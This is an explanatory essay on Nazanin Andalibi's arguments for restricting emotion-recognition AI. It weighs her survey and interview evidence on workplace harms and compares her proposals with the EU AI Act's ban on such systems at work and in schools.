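# Nazanin Andalibi's policy arguments for restricting or banning emotion recognition

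## What is emotion AI, and what has Andalibi said about it in public?

Emotion AI, or emotion recognition, is software that its makers say can infer how a person feels from face, voice, text, body signals or behavior. It grew out of affective computing, a field that the MIT engineer Rosalind Picard founded in the 1990s to make computers respond to their users' moods. Companies now sell emotion AI for call centers, job interviews, classrooms, cars and hospitals. The European Union bans it in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Nazanin Andalibi, who studies the people the software is used on, is one of the academics who want the country to regulate it.

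### From a voice to a label

Emotion AI can analyze anything a camera, microphone, wearable device or keyboard can record. It usually produces a label, sometimes with a number attached. In 2005, one program rated the Mona Lisa's expression 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026). Workplace products tend to use labels more relevant to employers, such as stress or distraction.

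MetLife, a US insurer, uses emotion AI in its call centers. The software measures the energy, pace and tone of an agent's voice, and when the agent sounds tired, it shows a coffee cup on the screen as a nudge to perk up, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*. The software infers tiredness from sound alone, and the employer sets the rule that a tired agent should sound livelier. NiCE and Genesys, two makers of call center software, apply the same kind of technology to callers. Their tools detect a frustrated customer and prompt the agent to slow down or show more empathy, as IEEE Spectrum described in *AI Is Learning to Read the Room* (2026).

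Scientists dispute whether feelings can be inferred from signals such as facial movements. Many products rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that all people share six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and show them on their faces in much the same way. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the research on facial movements and found weak evidence for reading emotions from them. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* cites Lisa Feldman Barrett, the Northeastern University psychologist who led that review, as saying that people in the US scowl only about 35% of the time when they are angry. Software that took a scowl as the sign of anger would miss roughly two in three angry people and wrongly flag people who scowl because they are concentrating. Errors can also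 affect some groups more than others. When the researcher Lauren Rhue ran photographs of NBA players through emotion AI in 2018, the software rated Black players as angrier than their white teammates, in some cases even when they were smiling.

People who build these systems concede much of this. "You need context, you need the signals, and you can still be wrong," Picard said in Tech Monitor's *Emotion recognition is mostly ineffective* (2022). The IEEE Spectrum article, which comes from Neurologyca, a company that sells emotion-sensing software, acknowledges that machines still cannot reliably interpret emotion. Neurologyca proposes using more context: the setting, the person's history, and how they react from one moment to the next. There is some evidence that this helps, since a South Korean team cut errors by 32% in 2024 by combining bodily, environmental and personal data. But that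 figure is hard to interpret without the original error rate, and using more context requires collecting more data about each worker, which strengthens the privacy objection.

### Andalibi's statements since 2022

Andalibi is an associate professor at the University of Michigan School of Information who studies how AI and social media affect marginalized people. With funding from the National Science Foundation, they have examined emotion AI in workplaces, hiring, social media and health care. They were scholar in residence at Digital Futures, a Swedish research center, from March to June 2026. According to the center's profile, *Nazanin Andalibi*, they have also given invited remarks at the Federal Trade Commission and are writing a book on AI that is claimed to infer feelings.

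In May 2022 the technology news site Protocol ran an article on why emotion AI "sets off warning bells" while sentiment analysis, which classifies the mood of a text, does not. Andalibi's comments challenged that distinction. They agreed that the misuse of facial analysis was a serious problem, but feared that a debate about faces and voices alone would let companies and regulators "simply shift to other sensitive data types". They said the harm would remain "even if and when there are no bias, validity or accuracy concerns", and they have kept to that objection since. The remarks appear in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Andalibi: Should AI technologies be used to detect emotions?* (2022).

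Two months later Tech Monitor, a business technology magazine, asked why companies kept buying software that scientists thought so little of. Andalibi said reform might have to wait until the public, and not only academics, believed the technology was failing. They said failures are hard to see, both for the people whose emotions the software labels and for the companies using it, because so little is known about how developers train the models. Auditing, they added, "remains very difficult". The university's summary of the interview, *Andalibi: Transparency and auditing is necessary to improve emotion recognition technology* (2022), says that the technology "doesn't work" and that reform will not come without a public outcry. "Doesn't work" is the university's wording, and Andalibi's claims in the Tech Monitor article, about hidden failures and difficult audits, are narrower.

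On March 6, 2024, Andalibi wrote for general readers in The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics. *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024) mostly reports research Andalibi did with colleagues on what workers expect from emotion AI. Andalibi also describes a range of scholarly responses, from reducing the software's bias to discrediting it altogether, and notes that some scholars "suggest banning emotion AI, at least until more is known about its implications". They do not say whether they agree. The article ends with harms that Andalibi thinks workers would suffer whether or not the software measures what its makers claim.

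Andalibi was less reticent three weeks later, when Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, asked what the EU's newly approved AI Act would mean for American schools. *Andalibi: The use of emotion-recognition technologies in the workplace is harming employees* (Hindi, 2024) quotes them as saying, "I would love to see the U.S. moving in this direction." They then listed harms to workers' privacy, well-being, performance and job security, along with bias and stigma.

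By early 2025, Andalibi's examples had moved beyond the workplace. On a podcast from the World Privacy Forum, a US privacy group, they asked what might happen if a platform knew, or thought it knew, that a user was depressed or anxious. Hindi (2025) reports in *Andalibi: Emotion recognition can pose harms to users, workers* that one possibility was advertising for products that would do that person no good. The phrase "or thinks it knows" extends the argument from 2022 to consumers, because a platform can exploit a guess about someone's mood even if the guess is wrong.

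Andalibi made their fullest policy statement in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), published that March in Interactions, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They write that the US must regulate both emotion AI and emotion data, meaning information about a person's feelings, whether the person stated it or a system inferred it. They argue that American rules "should follow the EU but go even further" and cover settings that the European law leaves out, such as health care. The following month they repeated the position in a press statement about a new survey, the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025). They called the EU ban imperfect but "a step in the right direction", and hoped that the US would do better.

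Andalibi's remarks from 2026 are more about ideas than legislation. In Digital Futures' interview *Exploring Emotion AI and Justice*, given during the Swedish residency, they name four recurring concerns:

- doubtful validity;
- "techno-solutionism", the habit of offering software as the fix for a social problem;
- surveillance that moves the authority to interpret feelings from individuals to institutions;
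- extra emotional labor, the work of managing one's feelings or their display to meet the demands of a job.

Andalibi makes no legislative demand. They co-led a workshop on "red and green lines" for AI, but it was about gendered health, so it is poor evidence of where they would draw lines for emotion AI.

The most prominent American article on the subject in 2026 was Ellen Cushing's May feature for The Atlantic, *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*. It discusses many of the issues Andalibi raises, including the worry that employees will have to act cheerful for a machine. The experts in The Decoder's account of the feature are Barrett and Rhue. Neither that account nor Tech Brew's mentions Andalibi, so the feature does not belong on the list of Andalibi's public statements without better evidence.

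### Does Andalibi want a ban?

In some settings, probably yes. In none of these remarks, though, do they ask for a total ban.

The evidence that Andalibi supports a partial ban comes from the Interactions article. The EU prohibited emotion AI at work and in education, so someone who wants the US to "follow the EU" is, on the natural reading, asking for a prohibition in those two places. "Go even further" is vaguer. Andalibi wants the law to cover other high-stakes settings, where a wrong or intrusive inference can deprive someone of a job, care, schooling or liberty, but does not specify whether it should forbid emotion AI there or put conditions on it. Several of their other proposals, such as requiring audits before deployment and making patent applicants show how and on whom they evaluated their inventions, make sense only if some of the software stays on the market.

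Andalibi was already welcoming the European approach in March 2024, the same month that their Conversation article mentioned a ban as other people's idea, without endorsing it. Their "moving in this direction" remark came 23 days after the article. The difference is better explained by the occasion, since the article reported research findings and the remark answered a question about European law. The dates therefore don't support reading their 2025 wish to go further than Europe as a conversion. Between March 2024 and March 2025, though, their emphasis moved from documenting harms to saying what legislators should do about them, and their proposals became far more specific.

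In 2022, Andalibi told Protocol they feared companies would respond to a fight over faces and voices by turning to other data. The proposal in the 2025 article would remedy this by protecting emotion data from any source, including a person's statement that they are sad and an inference from the posts they like.

In *What should we do with Emotion AI?*, a conference paper from November 2024, Andalibi, Stark and colleagues (2024) ask whether to "regulate, ban, promote, or re-imagine" the technology, and cite other scholars' calls for a ban. But the paper announces a panel discussion, and its six authors include Picard, who has founded two companies in the field, and a research manager at Google. A text that all six could agree on is weak evidence of what any one of them wants.

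### How much of it is there?

In the Conversation article, Andalibi writes that over 50% of large US employers use emotion AI to infer their employees' internal states. If so, the technology would already be common, and the case for acting quickly would be much stronger. But the sentence gives no survey, year or sample, and it does not define "use". The figure might include companies that search staff messages for angry words, or only those that score every agent's voice. Andalibi does not repeat it in the Interactions article a year later, where they write only that use in workplaces and human resources is rising. Without an identified survey, the 50% claim should carry no weight in a policy argument.

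The market forecasts have known authors but differ widely. Andalibi writes in Interactions that the emotion AI market should reach $446.6 billion by 2032. Allwork.Space's *Emotion-Reading AI Is Entering The Workplace, Raising New Questions About Employee Privacy* (2026) puts the market at under $3 billion today and around $9 billion by 2030, in line with the estimate in The Atlantic. The two-year difference in dates cannot explain the gap, since the market would have to grow about fiftyfold between 2030 and 2032.

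Most of the gap must come from what the forecasters count. Andalibi's figure comes from an October 2024 press release by the research firm Global Market Insights about the whole field of affective computing. Andalibi and their co-panelists describe emotion AI as one class of technology within that field. The $9 billion figure is for emotion AI specifically, so it is more relevant to anyone writing rules about that technology.

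That figure is also uncertain. Startup Daily put the market for emotion recognition at $34 billion in 2022, more than ten times what Allwork.Space reports for 2026. It forecast $62 billion for 2027, while Andalibi and colleagues cite $42.9 billion for the same year. Biometric Update's *A market for emotion recognition grows without tackling deep concerns by the public* reports an older forecast of $85 billion by 2025. These firms all predict growth, but they are plainly not measuring the same thing. Revenue also wouldn't show how many people the software is used on.

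MetLife has used voice analysis on its agents for years, and in 2026 Burger King began testing a headset chatbot that rates how friendly its workers sound. Andalibi's Interactions article draws on studies of 229 vendors offering emotion AI for employment and 86 patent applications for similar uses. The Irish Times reported in *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), partly from patent records, that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work. A patent shows what a company would like to be able to do, not necessarily what it does. Some companies have also pulled back, and by mid-2022 Microsoft had retreated from its earlier support for emotion recognition and the hiring platform HireVue had stopped using it to assess candidates.

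## Why does Andalibi think emotion AI should be restricted?

Andalibi's main argument is that emotion AI harms workers whether or not it is accurate. If it reads their feelings correctly, they lose emotional privacy (control over who can learn or infer what they feel) and have to put more effort into managing what they show. If it misreads their feelings, employers also judge them on feelings they never had. Better accuracy would reduce only this last harm. Andalibi also argues that the software tends to worsen the problems that vendors sell it to solve, such as stress, poor performance and unfair hiring.

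The evidence comes mostly from surveys and interviews that Andalibi and colleagues conducted. It supports the first argument better than the second, and neither argument justifies a ban without further premises.

### Harm in both cases

Andalibi argues at the end of their Conversation article that emotion AI is "panopticon-like" whether or not it works. The term refers to a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. If the software measures what its makers claim and developers have fixed its biases, an employer can find out that a worker resents a new policy or feels depressed, even if the worker has chosen not to say so. Workers who know this will try to look, or even feel, the way the employer wants. If the software doesn't work but the employer trusts it anyway, a worker can miss a promotion because of anger they didn't feel, and still has to perform for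 the software to avoid being misread.

In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich, Andalibi and colleagues suggest that more accurate software could deepen workers' loss of privacy and add to their emotional labor. Software that reads emotions better exposes more of them, so workers have to act harder to hide what they feel. *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, a summary of a research project on attitudes to the software, also reports that people find accurate inferences uncomfortable and a threat to their agency.

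Emotional labor depends on workers knowing about the software. If an employer ran it secretly, workers wouldn't have to act for it, but it would still invade their privacy. The privacy loss is clearest when the software works, because a wrong guess reveals nothing true. In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) reply that workers experience the software as reading their inner feelings, and that this perception has real consequences whatever the software's technical limits.

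In one research interview, a health care aide described a colleague whose employer used emotion AI to monitor how staff dealt with patients. When the employer brought up her negative emotions, the colleague felt forced to reveal a pregnancy she had not yet disclosed. The employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. Even a false reading could have led her to reveal the pregnancy, because she would still have had to explain the reading.

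Supervisors judged moods and demanded smiles long before emotion AI existed, so this could be an argument against bosses rather than software. Roemmich and colleagues answer that the software monitors automatically and continuously, and that it aims to detect feelings workers hide behind an outward display. Continuous monitoring seems to be a real difference even if the software is inaccurate, because a supervisor might listen to a few calls a week while a program can score all of them. But the software can reveal hidden feelings only if it works.

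So making emotion AI accurate would not fully answer Andalibi's objection. But the argument depends on the studies to show how large or common the harms are.

### What workers and job seekers report

Corvite and colleagues surveyed 395 US adults online. Of these, 289 came from a sample that matched the population by age, sex and race, and 106 came from an extra sample of people of color, trans and nonbinary people, and people with experience of mental illness. Respondents first rated 28 short scenarios in which their employer inferred their emotional state, either from speech and text or from images, for one of 14 purposes, such as diagnosing mental illness earlier than otherwise possible. They then described in their own words what benefits and risks they saw.

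About 32% of survey respondents saw no benefit to themselves. About 51% raised privacy concerns, 36% feared that employers would take false inferences at face value, and 33% feared unjust decisions about things like firing and promotion. The survey's scenarios suggested benefits and mentioned no risks, so any bias probably favored the technology.

These figures count only what people chose to mention, so someone who cares about privacy but wrote about something else isn't counted in the 51%. They also pool the representative sample with the extra one, so they don't estimate what Americans in general think. Respondents were imagining the software at their own workplace, though some were retired or out of work.

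The survey is also much better evidence about privacy than about emotional labor. Only 7.6% of respondents said they would change their behavior or feelings to suit the software, and 3.5% said they would refuse it, for example by quitting. One disabled respondent described the kind of emotional labor Andalibi has in mind, expecting to spend "a massive amount of energy masking" even when alone in their office, but few others volunteered anything similar.

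The interviews are more useful as evidence about emotional labor. Roemmich and colleagues spoke to 15 US workers in 2021, for about 90 minutes each. They left questions about privacy until last and avoided words like "surveillance" unless the participant used them first. Six workers knew that their employers used emotion AI. The other nine were not aware of any at their workplace and had to imagine it.

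One of the six, a customer service representative, said the software prompted her to smile more when it rated her as not perky enough, which she found exhausting. She and the health care aide, both Black women, described staying cheerful under monitoring while customers or patients were racist to them. A teacher said her employer analyzed her voice and facial expressions during remote lessons, coached her on how she should feel about her lesson plans, and warned that teachers who fell short might not get rehired. She came to feel that she wasn't allowed to have or show negative emotions at work.

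These accounts are good evidence that the harms happen, but they can't show how often, because there are only six and most come from public-facing jobs where employers already expected a cheerful manner.

Job seekers described similar problems. Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi (2024) interviewed 14 people in the US who had gone through job interviews that used emotion AI. According to Andalibi's Interactions article, the interviewees worried that the software would expect women to smile more, and that companies would sell or leak its conclusions about them. They also disliked having to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural. They only appreciated the convenience of recording an interview remotely in their own time, which, as Andalibi points out, doesn't require AI.

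None of these studies compared stress, output or hiring decisions before and after an employer introduced emotion AI. This gap matters more for Andalibi's second argument, which is about effects.

### Does emotion AI worsen the problems it is sold to solve?

Andalibi and colleagues analyzed material from 229 vendors and 86 patent applications, in which companies and inventors promised unbiased hiring, better performance and happier staff. Some patent applicants also proposed using the software to help decide whom to promote or fire. In Interactions, Andalibi calls it "striking" that people fear harm in the same areas where proponents promise improvement.

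The results from Corvite and colleagues allow a rough check, because they report how many respondents mentioned each hope and each fear.

| What vendors promise | Respondents who saw a possible benefit | Respondents who feared harm |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 30.6% more support; 15.9% earlier detection of illness | 50.9% loss of privacy; 5% misdiagnosis |
| Performance | 15.4% better management of work and workload | 8.1% worse performance |
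| Fairness | 3% less bias; 5% less stigma around mental health | 15.9% bias and discrimination; 2.3% more stigma |

About five times as many people feared that emotion AI would increase bias as hoped it would reduce it, which fits the pattern Andalibi describes. Whether the responses on well-being fit depends on whether loss of privacy counts as harm to well-being. Corvite and colleagues think it does, and one respondent said that knowing about the analysis would itself damage their mental health. But nearly twice as many people expected emotion AI to help performance as expected it to harm performance.

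Andalibi's summaries of the study also make a stronger claim than the study itself. The study concludes that emotion AI "may magnify" workers' existing problems. Andalibi's Conversation article says the findings indicate that it does exacerbate them, and the Interactions article says that it often does. Only the study's wording is defensible, because a survey of hopes and fears can't establish that stress rose or performance fell.

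Some measurements support the fairness argument. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn and Chance (2025) tested models that infer emotion from text on tweets written in African American English. Black annotators fluent in the dialect judged which tweets were really angry. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger 25% of the time in general American English and 60% of the time in African American English. These results come from tweets, not job interviews, but an employer who ran such a model on staff messages could expect a similar problem.

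Emotion AI could also make existing bias easier to defend. One manager whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed recalled firing a woman without cause, and thought emotion AI would have helped gather "concrete data" to "build a case" against the woman. The manager was speculating about software that, as far as she knew, her company didn't have. Still, a manager's own account of how she would use it is harder to dismiss than a worker's suspicion.

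### Are marginalized people less comfortable with it?

Andalibi often stresses the risk to marginalized groups, but their widest-ranging study of public comfort partly complicates this emphasis. In 2025, Andalibi, Shore Ingber and colleagues surveyed nearly 600 people in the US about 11 settings, including workplaces, job interviews, schools, cars, border control and children's toys. Comfort was low in all 11, even health care, the most accepted setting and one where proponents often celebrate the technology. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detected happiness or surprise.

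The press release from the University of Michigan School of Information says that minorities and people with disabilities were significantly less comfortable. It also says that people of color were more comfortable than white people in most settings, with exceptions including public spaces and job interviews. The two statements are compatible only if "minorities" doesn't mean racial minorities as a whole.

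Andalibi also co-wrote a separate survey about AI in general, which found a similar split. Disabled participants were more negative than nondisabled ones, while people of color, especially Black participants, were more positive than white ones, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*. The headline of another university article on the study, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025), obscures this split.

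The earlier workplace survey suggests the same thing. People from marginalized groups made up 71.7% of those who saw no benefit in emotion AI, but 82.6% of those who thought it could bring them more support. The higher share in the second group would make sense if employers currently support marginalized people least.

Disabled people are less comfortable with emotion AI, but in most settings people of color are not, so discomfort can't be generalized to all marginalized people. Comfort is also a poor guide to risk, since Dorn and Chance's results suggest that Black workers could face more false readings of anger however they feel about the technology. In job interviews, where people of color were not the more comfortable group, such a reading could keep someone from being hired. Andalibi's case for protecting marginalized groups is stronger when it rests on unequal errors and unequal power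 than on unequal discomfort.

### From harm to a ban

Many legal workplace technologies harm someone, so showing that emotion AI causes harm isn't enough to justify a ban. Andalibi's case also depends on the benefits being too small to outweigh the harm, workers' consent being mostly meaningless, and milder rules being inadequate.

The main benefits defenders claim are safety, support for struggling workers and less biased hiring. Safety is the most convincing. A production supervisor who spoke to Roemmich and colleagues worked around dangerous machinery and thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents, although she also worried that the software would misread her face. In the survey, 10.9% of respondents mentioned safety, often meaning that the software could detect coworkers who might hurt themselves or others. The case for that use is much weaker than the case for detecting fatigue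 because, as the same supervisor observed, a person can be furious without intending to act on it.

The benefit to well-being depends on what the employer does with the information. Respondents who hoped for support tended to add a condition, such as having a fair employer. An employer who meets that condition could also just ask workers how they feel. One social worker told Roemmich and colleagues that she didn't mind surveys about her feelings because she could decide what to answer. Measuring emotional signals can be worthwhile in medicine, and IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, describes work by Picard's group on autism, migraine and epilepsy. But that group measures several signals in a specific context and states the limitations, so we can infer little from its work about scoring call center agents.

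Defenders of emotion AI in hiring can reasonably say that the alternative to biased software is a biased interviewer. One respondent to the workplace survey, a transgender East Asian woman looking for work, hoped that software would help her avoid that bias. In Dorn and Chance's study, annotators from outside the Black community, like the models, relied more on profanity when judging anger than Black annotators did. The models therefore don't seem uniquely prejudiced, but they don't offer an escape from human prejudice either. Settling whether the software is less biased than interviewers would take a direct comparison of hiring decisions made with and without it, which Andalibi's studies don't provide.

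The premise about consent has better support. Of the six workers who knew they had experienced emotion AI, only one said their employer had asked for consent. He worked in a call center that monitored staff through their webcams, and he said staff had to sign to keep their jobs. A coworker who didn't sign had to leave.

Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, reached a similar conclusion without Andalibi's involvement. They held six focus groups, with 15 participants in total, about an imaginary app that tracked workers' well-being. The app was optional and reported its findings to the worker, but managers encouraged people to use it. The researchers asked whether consent could be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Participants said the imbalance of power at work would make it hard to refuse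 even this app. They also suggested changes to the technology and to company policy that might make consent more meaningful. The study therefore shows that formal agreement is not enough for meaningful consent, but it does not show that workers can never meaningfully consent.

The least certain premise is that milder rules would fail. If Andalibi's first argument is right, audits can't be sufficient, because they check accuracy and bias, and even an accurate, unbiased system would reduce privacy. Andalibi still recommends audits, which makes sense for uses that remain legal. Confidentiality and consent rules are a more serious alternative. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi tested reactions to these rules by telling respondents to assume both, and judgments were still generally unfavorable. The ratings came from the same survey project that Corvite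 and colleagues used, so this is not independent evidence, but the samples were larger, with 300 people in a representative group and 385 from minoritized groups.

That result suggests that consent forms and confidentiality promises would not reassure most people, though it doesn't show that such rules would fail to protect them. In the workplace, people also judged the software more favorably when it was meant to promote safety, improve mental health resources or support the mental health of a group, and less favorably when it was meant to diagnose individuals.

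Andalibi's co-authored papers recommend different responses. *Emotion AI at Work* says that neither technical fixes nor policy can mitigate many of the harms, and recommends refusing the technology in the first place. Roemmich and Andalibi instead call for treating emotional information as sensitive data and minimizing inferences. The survey results fit a ban on scoring individual workers, with exceptions for narrow safety uses, better than they fit a total ban.

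## How does the EU's ban compare with what Andalibi asks for?

The EU bans most emotion AI in workplaces and education if it uses biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or bodily behavior, such as face, voice or gait. Andalibi wants American law to do at least that much. They also want it to protect people in other high-stakes settings and to cover emotion data from any source, neither of which the EU ban does. European hospitals may still use emotion AI on patients, and employers can probably still use it to analyze what their staff write.

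### What the EU prohibits

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, forbids anyone to sell, introduce or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban therefore binds software makers as well as employers and schools. According to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, did not include the workplace ban in its 2021 proposal for the Act.

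The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the most detailed reading of the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include remote work, contractors, volunteers and job applicants. It interprets education to include students of any age and applicants. Someone can choose to learn a language with an app that infers emotions, but a school can't require its students to use it.

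Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" does, and the Commission applies that definition to the ban for consistency. The Commission interprets biometric data broadly, counting typing rhythm, heartbeat and brain activity as well as face and voice, but not the content of written text.

The ban also applies only to software that infers an emotion or intention. Detecting an expression doesn't count, and neither does detecting pain or fatigue, which the Act treats as physical states. The Commission says, for example, that a broadcaster may track how often its news presenters smile. An employer could therefore still use a program that only counts smiles to press agents to smile more, which leaves a gap in the protection against emotional labor. MetLife's coffee cup would be another hard case in Europe, since software that detects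 only tiredness arguably doesn't infer an emotion.

The European Commission reads the two exceptions narrowly. Medical uses include tools that assist autistic employees and therapy with approved medical devices. Screening staff for burnout or depression doesn't qualify, nor does general stress monitoring. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer could measure the stress of someone who works with dangerous chemicals, but couldn't use the readings to judge that person's performance.

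These limits prohibit much of what vendors sell as well-being software but still allow the accident prevention that some workers in Andalibi's studies valued. The resulting ban is close to the limited one that those studies best support.

The EU's reasons also overlap with Andalibi's. Recital 44, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, cites doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also warns of discrimination and intrusion, especially where power is unequal, as at work or school. Better software might remove the scientific doubts, but it would still be intrusive, and employers would still have power over workers. To that extent, the EU accepts Andalibi's main argument that accuracy would not make emotion AI harmless.

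### Dates, fines and enforcement

The EU's ban has applied since February 2, 2025, a month before Andalibi's Interactions article appeared. The article gives the date as August 1, 2024, which is when the AI Act entered into force. The mistake doesn't affect Andalibi's argument.

The rules for enforcing the prohibitions applied only from August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). At the time of that report, in May 2026, member states were still designating enforcement authorities. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which describes supervision as highly fragmented.

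Authorities have begun to act on the EU's AI prohibitions. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections, which covered telemarketing among other industries. Telemarketers might well use voice analysis, but the inspections concerned prohibited AI practices as a group, and an inspection is not a penalty. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* lists call centers that track employees' emotions by webcam and voice as an example of what the law forbids. European call centers therefore have a clear warning, but it is too early to say how well the ban works.

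Emotion AI that uses biometric data is legal outside work and education, but the Act classes it as "high-risk". Makers of high-risk systems must meet standards for their training data, document how the system works and assess whether it complies with the Act. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

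The same law exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For most other emotion AI, the delay gives companies 16 more months to sell products that may never have to meet the high-risk rules.

Organizations that use emotion AI outside the banned settings have to tell the people exposed to it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponement doesn't affect this duty, which started on time. The amendments also left the emotion AI ban unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that legislators added two prohibitions, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

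### Should the ban cover health care?

In Interactions, Andalibi calls the EU's attention to emotion AI "well justified and commendable" but argues that the law "does not adequately protect against harms" because it leaves out other high-stakes settings. Their main example is health care. Proponents hope that emotion AI will make diagnosis less biased, improve care and help patients communicate with clinicians. Andalibi replies that patients may still face significant harms, such as having less influence over decisions about their own care.

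To support this, Andalibi cites a 2024 paper they wrote with Karizat, Vinson and Parthasarathy, *Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary*, which uses patent applications to speculate about the ethics of emotion AI that monitors mental health. A patient might lose influence if they say they are coping but the software labels them depressed and a clinician believes the software. But patent applications can't show what happened to any patient, so the study is a good reason to test such products before hospitals rely on them, but a weaker reason to ban them.

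Andalibi could make a stronger case for extending the ban to health care by using the EU's reasoning. If the ban exists because workers and students have little power, patients seem to qualify too, since a sick person may depend on a clinician at least as much as a worker does on a manager. The best reply is that clinicians should be using the software for the patient's benefit, while an employer scoring its workers' emotions is mostly serving itself. That reply fails when an institution uses the software's results against the patient, for example to refuse treatment or to justify keeping them in a psychiatric ward. A ban on those uses would be easier to defend than a ban on all emotion AI in health care.

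Banning medical uses could also sacrifice benefits. The European Commission lists detecting depression and preventing suicide among the medical uses of emotion AI, and Recital 44 is the basis for exempting medical uses even at work. Patients also have the protection of medical device law, which sets strict requirements for software that counts as a medical device, and of data protection law, which applies whether or not it does. Health care was also the least unpopular setting in Andalibi's 2025 survey.

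Those protections are weakest for products that avoid the medical label. One EU country raised the problem of self-help therapy chatbots, which companies present as well-being tools. The European Commission answered that the most harmful ones might fall under the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation, and that those with emotion recognition count as high-risk. It promised to monitor the others. But if "emotion recognition" requires biometric data, a chatbot that infers a user's mood only from typed words isn't high-risk on that ground, even though it may handle the kind of emotion data that Andalibi wants to protect.

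Others besides Andalibi want a wider ban. The European Commission received 547 responses to a consultation in mid-2025, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions. Many of the suggestions about biometrics were to extend the emotion AI ban, for example to migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights, but marked the issue for further consideration. Those rules had not yet started to apply, so there could hardly have been any evidence of how well they worked. The Commission's answer is a reason to wait, but it doesn't show that Andalibi is wrong.

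Some people in the industry think the ban is already too wide. Michel Valstar, chief executive of the emotion AI company BlueSkeye, warned that it might prevent the software from being used to teach doctors a better bedside manner, according to Business Reporter's *The ban of the EU's AI Act on emotion AI*. The guidelines largely meet this objection by allowing employers to use emotion AI for personal training if the results don't reach human resources staff and can't affect the trainee's assessment or promotion. But this permission isn't in Article 5 itself, and a trainee would find it hard to check where the results had gone.

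### Four cases

The table applies the Commission's interpretation to four uses of emotion AI.

| Use | Does the ban apply? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a call center agent's voice for anger | Yes | Using the scores only for training, with no effect on the agent's job |
| Inferring emotions from the wording of employees' messages | No | Analyzing typing rhythm too, or a court ruling that the ban isn't limited to biometric data |
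| Rating a job applicant's face and voice in a video interview | Yes | Analyzing only a transcript of the answers |
| Monitoring a patient's emotions | No | Using the system to assess staff |

The call center case is the clearest because the European Commission uses it as an example, crediting it in a footnote to the 2023 study of workplace patent applications that Andalibi wrote with Karen Boyd. Andalibi's research has therefore helped explain the law they want the US to follow. But the ban doesn't protect callers. Companies could keep using the NiCE and Genesys tools that prompt agents to show empathy, as long as the tools analyze only the customer, so agents would still have to do the emotional labor.

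For job applicants, the ban removes most of what Andalibi's participants objected to, and employers can still offer the recorded interviews that participants found convenient. The remaining risk is that an employer transcribes the recording and looks for emotions in the words.

A hospital can legally use a camera to infer patients' distress, but its managers can't use the same camera to check whether nurses seem cheerful. The European Commission accepts that a system aimed at patients will sometimes pick up staff, and requires hospitals to use safeguards and make sure employees don't suffer for it. The ban would therefore cover monitoring of the health care aide's colleague in Andalibi's research, but not of the patients in the same room.

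### Does the ban push employers toward text?

The EU's rules give employers a reason to switch from faces and voices to other data, as Andalibi warned in 2022. A call center that has to stop scoring the sound of its agents' voices could transcribe the calls and score the words instead. This would probably be legal, and the employer could learn much the same thing about the worker. The duty to inform people about emotion recognition wouldn't apply either, because the Commission limits that duty, like the ban, to systems that use biometric data.

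Switching to text would not make the inferences more reliable. Dorn and Chance found that a text-only model was too quick to detect anger in African American English. An employer could therefore comply with the ban by adopting text-based software that treats Black workers worse than the software it replaced.

Andalibi was right that rules about faces and voices would leave a gap, but the gap alone doesn't show that employers are switching to text analysis. To confirm that prediction, someone would have to show that European companies dropped voice or face analysis after February 2025 and bought text analysis to replace it. A general rise in text analysis wouldn't be enough, since it might have happened without the ban.

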